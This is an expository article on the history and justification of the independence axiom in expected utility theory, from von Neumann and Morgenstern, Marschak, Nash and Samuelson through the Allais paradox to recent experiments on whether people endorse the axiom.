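She is indifferent between the original lotteries but not between the mixtures. So the mixture of the class with score 0.5 and the class with score 0 is not well defined, because it would need a score of both 0.33 and 0.25.

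In Marschak's triangle, drawn as before, her indifference lines are straight but not parallel. If we extended them, they would all meet at (1, 1), outside the triangle. The slope is 1 for a score of 0.5, 2 for a score of one third, and 3 for a score of 0.25.

Chew Soo Hong and Peter Fishburn developed theories of this type in 1983 as alternatives to expected utility. These theories keep independence within each indifference class, so mixing equally good lotteries gives an equally good lottery. They drop independence when the third lottery, which is mixed with each of two equally good ones, is better or worse than those two.

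### Did the axioms rule out a love of gambling?

After presenting the axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern ask, "Have we not shown too much?" No axiom mentions expected values, yet the axioms imply that the utility of a mixture is the average of the utilities of its parts. They wonder whether they have brought in the averaging "in some oblique way". A person might enjoy or dislike the act of taking a chance, and an average of utilities seems not to account for this.

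Von Neumann and Morgenstern reply that their axioms do not try to avoid such a "utility of gambling". They think the axiom that comes closest to excluding it is 3:C:b, which makes two successive draws equivalent to one, and they find that axiom plausible unless economists acquire a much more refined psychology. They have also practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", so at this level nobody can describe a separate utility of gambling without contradiction. Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, takes the passage as a clear statement that the theory disregards the utility or disutility of gambling.

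But 3:C:b is only part of the explanation. The gambler from the proof, who prefers an even chance of £40 or £100 to £100 for certain, may not care whether there are one or two draws. She violates 3:B:b, because she ranks a mixture above its better ingredient. Earlier in the chapter, von Neumann and Morgenstern simply call it clear that someone who prefers one thing to each of two others also prefers it to an even chance of those two. The person who gives the middle outcome double weight satisfies both 3:B and 3:C as conditions on lotteries, yet no utility function has expected values that match her preferences. Only the step from mixing events to mixing utilities, which indirectly introduces the averaging, excludes this person.

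### The same condition in the theory of averages

Fishburn and Wakker recount that mathematicians working on averages had studied an equivalent condition more than a decade earlier. Besides the arithmetic mean, we can form other averages by applying an increasing function u to each number, taking the arithmetic mean of the results and then reversing the function. If u is the square root, an even chance of £0 or £100 has an average of £25, since the square roots are 0 and 10, their mean is 5, and 5² is 25. If a person's utility for money is its square root, £25 is also the certain sum she finds exactly as good as the gamble.

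In 1930 Mitio Nagumo and Andrey Kolmogorov separately worked out which averages have this form. Their main condition is that the overall average stays the same when we replace some of the numbers by their own average. The geometric mean meets this condition. For example, the geometric mean of 1, 4 and 16 is 4, and it is still 4 if we replace each of 1 and 4 by their geometric mean, 2. The median doesn't meet it. The median of 1, 4 and 16 is also 4, but it falls to 2.5 if we replace each of 1 and 4 by their median, 2.5.

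Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, stated a version for probability distributions in 1931. If two distributions have the same average, then mixing each with a third in the same proportion leaves their averages equal. If the "average" of a lottery is taken to mean the sum of money that is as good as the lottery, this is the substitution form of independence. De Finetti did not mention this application. These results also start from numbers rather than preferences, so they apply to a person's choices only if every lottery is as good to her as some certain sum.

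### Who stated the axiom first?

Independence entered decision theory in the late 1940s, when several people noticed that anyone who maximizes expected utility must satisfy it. Marschak circulated a first version of his paper in 1948. In 1949 the statistician Herman Rubin included independence in a working paper, in the "if and only if" form. That December, Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation identified the gap in von Neumann and Morgenstern's account in a memorandum. He suggested that their utilities were indifference classes, and added that this would strictly require a further axiom: if two objects have the same utility, and each is mixed with a third object in the same proportion, the resulting options also have the same utility.

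The first published statements of independence appeared in the same 1950 issue of the journal *Econometrica*. One was Postulate IV in Marschak's paper. The other was the fifth assumption about individual preferences in "The Bargaining Problem", by the mathematician John Nash, who needed numerical utilities for a theory of how two people divide the gains from a deal. Both used the substitution form. Neither Marschak nor Nash said the condition was new, and Nash did not mention that it was missing from *Theory of Games*.

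Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility*, argue that Nash reached the condition independently of Marschak's circle. Wakker (2015) summarizes the letters behind this argument in *Background Material for John Nash's Independent Discovery of Independence*. Samuelson wrote in 1992 that "Nash was a loner" and that he knew of no influences on him. In letters from 1991, Kenneth Arrow described exchanges among Marschak, Rubin, Dalkey and others, but did not name Nash among them. Nash told Wakker in 1998 that he had assumed at the time that the condition and its connection with expected utility were already known. These are memories from four decades later, and the absence of Nash's name from Arrow's account is weak evidence, but nothing in the letters contradicts the argument. Bleichrodt and colleagues also call Nash and Marschak the first to state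 independence, which is true only of published work, since Rubin and Dalkey had both written it down in 1949.

Dalkey's explanation went largely unnoticed, and economists remained confused about how a correct theorem could lack such an important axiom. In 1952 the French economist Edmond Malinvaud explained in a one-page note in *Econometrica* that von Neumann and Morgenstern had mixed indifference classes and so had already assumed independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied in the preface to their 1953 edition that their discussion of "natural operations" covered "the relevant substrate of the Samuelson-Malinvaud 'independence axiom'". Fishburn and Wakker agree that the mathematics was correct but, like Marschak in 1950, consider the choice of basic objects unfortunate because people choose between lotteries, not between classes of them.

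The preface credits the axiom to Samuelson, as did an editorial note in *Econometrica* in 1952. HET Website's *The Early Debates* still lists Samuelson as having proposed it independently of Marschak. But Samuelson recalled that Marschak had first pointed it out to him, in 1950. Samuelson had doubts at first, and his own contributions were the name "strong independence" and an argument for accepting the axiom.

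## Why did Marschak and Samuelson think a reasonable person must accept it?

Marschak and Samuelson both defended independence by pointing out that a lottery pays only one of its prizes. Two goods may be worth more together than apart, but you never receive two of a lottery's prizes together, so this is no reason to value one prize differently because of another. This argument answers an early objection to the axiom, but not Maurice Allais's later objection that people may reasonably care about what they could have had.

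### A norm, like a rule of logic

Marschak holds that one "should" maximize expected utility in the same sense that a builder should multiply a room's length and width, rather than add them, to find its floor area. The rule holds even though people sometimes get it wrong. Marschak therefore treats the choice of such rules as a problem in logic, not psychology. Since he never claims that people follow them, showing that people violate independence does not by itself refute him.

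A builder who adds a room's length and width instead of multiplying them will order the wrong amount of flooring, but preferences have no similar test, so Marschak appeals to intuition. Given his other postulates, the substitution form of independence is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. Anyone who finds substitution more obvious than averaging utilities therefore has a reason to accept the averaging too.

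In *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility* (1950), Marschak concludes that gambling is compatible with his postulates but "love of danger" is not. In his view, a reasonable person may buy an overpriced lottery ticket because the jackpot would change their life, but not because they enjoy the risk itself.

### "And" is not "either-or"

Independence applies to having a chance of one thing or another, not to having two things together. If you like a country house exactly as much as a city house, you might still reasonably prefer a country house and a car to a city house and a car, because a car is more useful in the country. Independence allows this preference. Marschak attributes the impression that it doesn't to the word "combination", which people use with both meanings.

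He asks the reader to imagine two urns. In each, 20% of the tickets are marked "car". The other 80% are marked "country house" in one urn and "city house" in the other. He then asks whether someone who likes the houses equally has any reason to prefer one urn. The car would be more useful in the country, but nobody who draws a car also gets a house.

Goods can still complement each other within a single outcome. We could give each house alone a utility of 10, the city house with a car 12 and the country house with a car 15. These numbers are consistent with the theorem, because "country house and car" is a separate outcome from "country house". Independence rules out only complementarity between outcomes that exclude each other.

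### An argument from the long run

Marschak also tried to justify maximizing expected utility by its long-run results. He considered the rule of choosing a strategy that becomes almost certain, as time goes on, to do at least as well as any other. He proved that people who maximize expected utility satisfy this rule if the variance of their utility shrinks to zero as the time horizon grows. But he called this assumption "hardly plausible", and conceded that the result might not hold under any plausible conditions.

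The two rules can conflict. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, doubling her stake on heads and losing it on tails. If her utility equals her wealth, she maximizes expected utility by staking everything on every toss. Her expected wealth grows by 20% a toss. But her chance of having any money left after 20 tosses is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, so someone who never bets will almost certainly end up richer.

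Samuelson later rejected this kind of long-run reasoning. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, he argues that looking at the probability of a gain is not enough. His example is Nicholas Bernoulli's coin-tossing game, which has an infinite expected payoff. However much you pay for each game, you are almost certain to come out ahead if you play often enough. If you followed a long-run rule, you would therefore accept any price.

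### How Samuelson changed his mind

Samuelson initially opposed expected utility. Between mid-April and early May 1950 he wrote three papers attacking von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but by 1952 he firmly supported them. Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, reconstructs this change from Samuelson's correspondence with Savage, Friedman and Marschak.

According to the HET Website, one of Samuelson's early complaints was that the theory seemed to bring back measurable utility, which economists had abandoned in favour of rankings. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a short summary of Moscati's article, explains that he also thought of expected utility as a convenient approximation. Friedman and Savage had argued in 1948 that people buy both insurance and lottery tickets because the utility of money rises ever more slowly over some ranges and ever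 faster over others. Samuelson replied that Dostoyevsky had as much to teach about gambling as Pascal.

Savage gave up the claim that betweenness was enough for expected utility, and Samuelson accepted that independence was a reasonable requirement. Fishburn and Wakker report that Savage first persuaded Samuelson with a book-making argument, which aims to show that someone who violates the axiom will agree to trades that leave her worse off whatever happens.

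Such an argument might start with a person who prefers P to Q, but prefers a mixture of Q and R to the same mixture of P and R. She owns the mixture of P and R, and pays a penny to exchange it for the mixture of Q and R. If the draw gives her R, she has R minus a penny. If it gives her Q, she pays another penny to exchange Q for P, and has P minus two pennies. In both cases she would have done better not to trade.

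This argument assumes that she still prefers P to Q after the draw, when she knows she has missed R. If missing R changes how she feels about P and Q, she may refuse the second trade. Several later theorists split independence into separate principles about choices over time and dropped the one they found hardest to defend.

According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility*, an argument in another letter from Savage finally persuaded Samuelson. Savage argued that "any sane preferer" would choose an action that never has a worse consequence than another and has a better one in some possible event. So if you prefer P to Q, you should prefer a mixture of P and R to the same mixture of Q and R, just as you should book the weekend by the sea in the earlier example.

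This derivation counts P and Q as "consequences", although they may be lotteries. If only final outcomes count as consequences, Savage's principle is too weak to imply independence. The person in the earlier example who gives the middle outcome double weight always prefers to replace a final outcome with a better one, but violates independence. To rule out her preferences, we must also assume that a lottery is worth the same to her in a mixture as on its own.

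Savage developed the idea into the sure-thing principle, which doesn't require known probabilities. Suppose a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican would win the next election, and also if he knew that the Democrat would. Then he should buy it even if he doesn't know who will win. More generally, a preference between two actions should not depend on events in which both have the same consequence. For example, if two bets on a three-horse race both pay $3 when the first horse wins, raising that payment to $4 in both should not change which bet you prefer. The principle is equivalent to independence when probabilities are known, preferences depend only on those probabilities, and the usual ordering and continuity conditions hold, but Fishburn and Wakker show that it does not imply expected utility on its own.

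### Samuelson's defence of 1952

Samuelson came to prefer an argument of his own, reached after "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'". Von Neumann and Morgenstern had used these words to explain why the two parts of a mixture cannot complement each other. In *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952), Samuelson built his defence of the axiom on them. A tossed coin lands either heads or tails. If it lands heads, you never receive the prize for tails, so that prize should not "contaminate" your choice of a prize for heads.

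Samuelson's paper was part of a symposium in *Econometrica*. In *Ordinal Preferences or Cardinal Utility?* (1952), by Wold, Shackle and Savage, the statistician Herman Wold discussed lottery tickets that give the holder weekly quantities of milk and wine. Such goods raise a natural worry about complementarity, since many people would rather have some of each than a lot of one. Samuelson replied that the axioms apply in the same way whether the prizes are bundles of goods or sums of money.

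*Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence* (Selden, 2013) gives a formula for preferences that ignore this reply. Suppose a person scores a lottery by multiplying the average square root of her litres of milk by the average square root of her litres of wine. Nine litres of milk and one of wine score 3 × 1 = 3, and so do one litre of milk and nine of wine. But a coin toss between these two bundles scores 2 × 2 = 4. She prefers the toss to either bundle, as if she could drink the milk from one with the wine from the other. She still satisfies independence whenever the amount of one good is fixed.

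The reply depends on how often the lottery is drawn. If a single draw fixes the holder's supply permanently, she gets only one of the bundles. If there is a new draw every week, she will probably receive both within a month and can save some wine for later. She should then compare whole sequences of weekly supplies, because those are the outcomes that exclude each other.

Another contributor, Alan Manne, compared probability mixtures with gasoline blends. Two fuels with the same octane rating can produce blends with different ratings when each is mixed with the same third fuel. But the fuels in a blend burn together, while a lottery delivers only one of its prizes, so Samuelson's argument also works against this comparison.

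### What might have happened

The argument from exclusivity shows that you cannot use two prizes together, but not that missing one leaves your enjoyment of the other unchanged.

The HET Website gives an example with two travel agencies. One offers an 80% chance of a trip to Paris and the other an 80% chance of a trip to London. Both otherwise give you a ticket to a film set in Paris. You prefer Paris to London, so by independence you should choose the first agency. But you may sit through the film cursing your luck if you have missed a trip to Paris, whereas you might enjoy it after missing a trip to London. The film is worth less to you because of what you missed, even though you don't imagine that you could have both it and the trip.

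A person could also care about the risk of a lottery as a whole. The person described earlier, who penalises variance, does so without confusing "and" with "either-or". Marschak and Samuelson therefore need a further premise, that the value of an outcome does not depend on what else might have happened.

### Allais's choices

Allais challenged this premise in 1952, the year of Samuelson's paper, when supporters and opponents of expected utility met in Paris. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais was concerned with the "rational man", not the "real man". Allais thought prudent people could reasonably violate independence, so he was disputing the normative claim that Marschak and Samuelson defended.

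Imagine drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. The prizes are in millions of old French francs:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because a 10% chance of 500 million seems better than an 11% chance of 100 million.

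No utility function allows both preferences. If A is better than B, then

u(100) > 0.89u(100) + 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

If D is better than C, then

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(100),

which contradicts the previous result.

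Let L be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of 500 million and otherwise nothing. A and B both give an 89% chance of 100 million. In the remaining 11% of cases, A gives 100 million and B gives L. C and D are the same as A and B, respectively, except that they give nothing in the 89% of cases. By independence, someone who prefers A to B must prefer 100 million to L, and so must prefer C to D. Mongin points out that one could blame reduction instead of independence, since this step uses both.

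A person might defend these choices by saying that drawing ticket 100 would feel much worse after choosing B than after choosing D, because choosing B meant giving up a certain fortune, while with D she would probably have won nothing anyway.

### Two replies

Savage admitted that he too had at first preferred A to B and D to C. He then arranged the prizes by ticket number, as in the table. Within each pair, both lotteries give the same prize for tickets 1–89, so he ignored those tickets. The remaining columns are identical for the two pairs. Since he still preferred A to B, he changed his other preference and chose C over D. He wrote "I have corrected an error" in a passage that Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) quote at the start of *When Choices Are Mistakes*.

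But the tickets could be arranged differently without changing either lottery's probabilities. If C paid on tickets 1–11 and D on tickets 12–21, C and D would no longer match A and B column by column. Fishburn and Wakker note that Savage's table represents the problem fairly only if preferences depend solely on the probabilities of the outcomes. Someone who expects to regret a choice when she sees what the other lottery would have paid may reject that assumption. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) similarly suggests that the dispute between Allais and Savage can be recast as one about transitivity and reduction.

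Another reply is to keep both preferences but count winning nothing after giving up a certain 100 million as a different outcome from simply winning nothing. Suppose a person assigns utility 0 to simply winning nothing, 1 to 100 million, 1.5 to 500 million and −5 to winning nothing after giving up a certain 100 million. Then A has expected utility 1 and B has 0.89 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.99, while C has 0.11 and D has 0.15. She therefore maximizes expected utility by preferring A to B and D to C.

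But if we can redescribe outcomes whenever we like, no choices can ever violate independence. The theorem also requires her to rank every lottery over the listed outcomes, including an impossible one that gives her "nothing, after giving up a certain 100 million" in a choice where nobody had offered her a certain 100 million. If we allow redescription only for differences that a reasonable person may care about, we have to decide whether disappointment is one of them before we can apply the axiom, and Allais and Savage disagreed about that.

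### Do people want to follow the axiom?

Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952, and 46% of the 101 replies he analysed violated expected utility in his example. Mongin reports that in five later studies, published between 1968 and 1979, the share of violations ranged from 27% to 61%, with most results below 42%. Most people who violated the theory chose A and D rather than B and C. Careless mistakes alone would not obviously favour either pattern. The violations also persisted when researchers replaced the certain prize with some kinds of risky lottery.

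These results don't show whether people would stand by their choices. To find out, Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an experiment with 110 participants, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They presented six axioms as rules, using coloured circles to stand for lotteries with prizes of up to $30. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it determine their choice or to choose for themselves, knowing that their payment might depend on the decision. Eighty-three percent selected independence. Only 14% selected a control rule that reversed its conclusion, so participants were not simply accepting every rule.

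The participants then chose between lotteries, and 75% of those who had selected independence violated it. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict between a rule and their choices, and let them change either, both or neither. Across all six axioms, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of violations, gave up the rule in only 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%. Many people therefore seem to react to their violations as Savage did, but a large minority endorse a rule and still keep the choices that break it.

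Other experiments find less support for the axioms. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) used a modified version of this design, which also let participants revise conflicting choices. Their axioms included branch independence, which Allais's choices violate. It requires that replacing the part two mixtures share should not change which one you prefer. In the 2026 version of the paper, the share of participants who initially selected an axiom ranges from about 40% to over 80%. About a quarter of participants broke an axiom in a way that allowed a clear interpretation, and nearly 70% of these violations were intentional.

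How researchers display the lotteries also matters. In *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, participants selected the axioms less often than in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, and those who violated an axiom were more likely to keep their choice and drop the axiom. The number of violations also changed when the display didn't clearly show which prizes of the two lotteries would occur together. Savage's table does show this clearly, so his change of mind may have depended partly on how he laid out the tickets.
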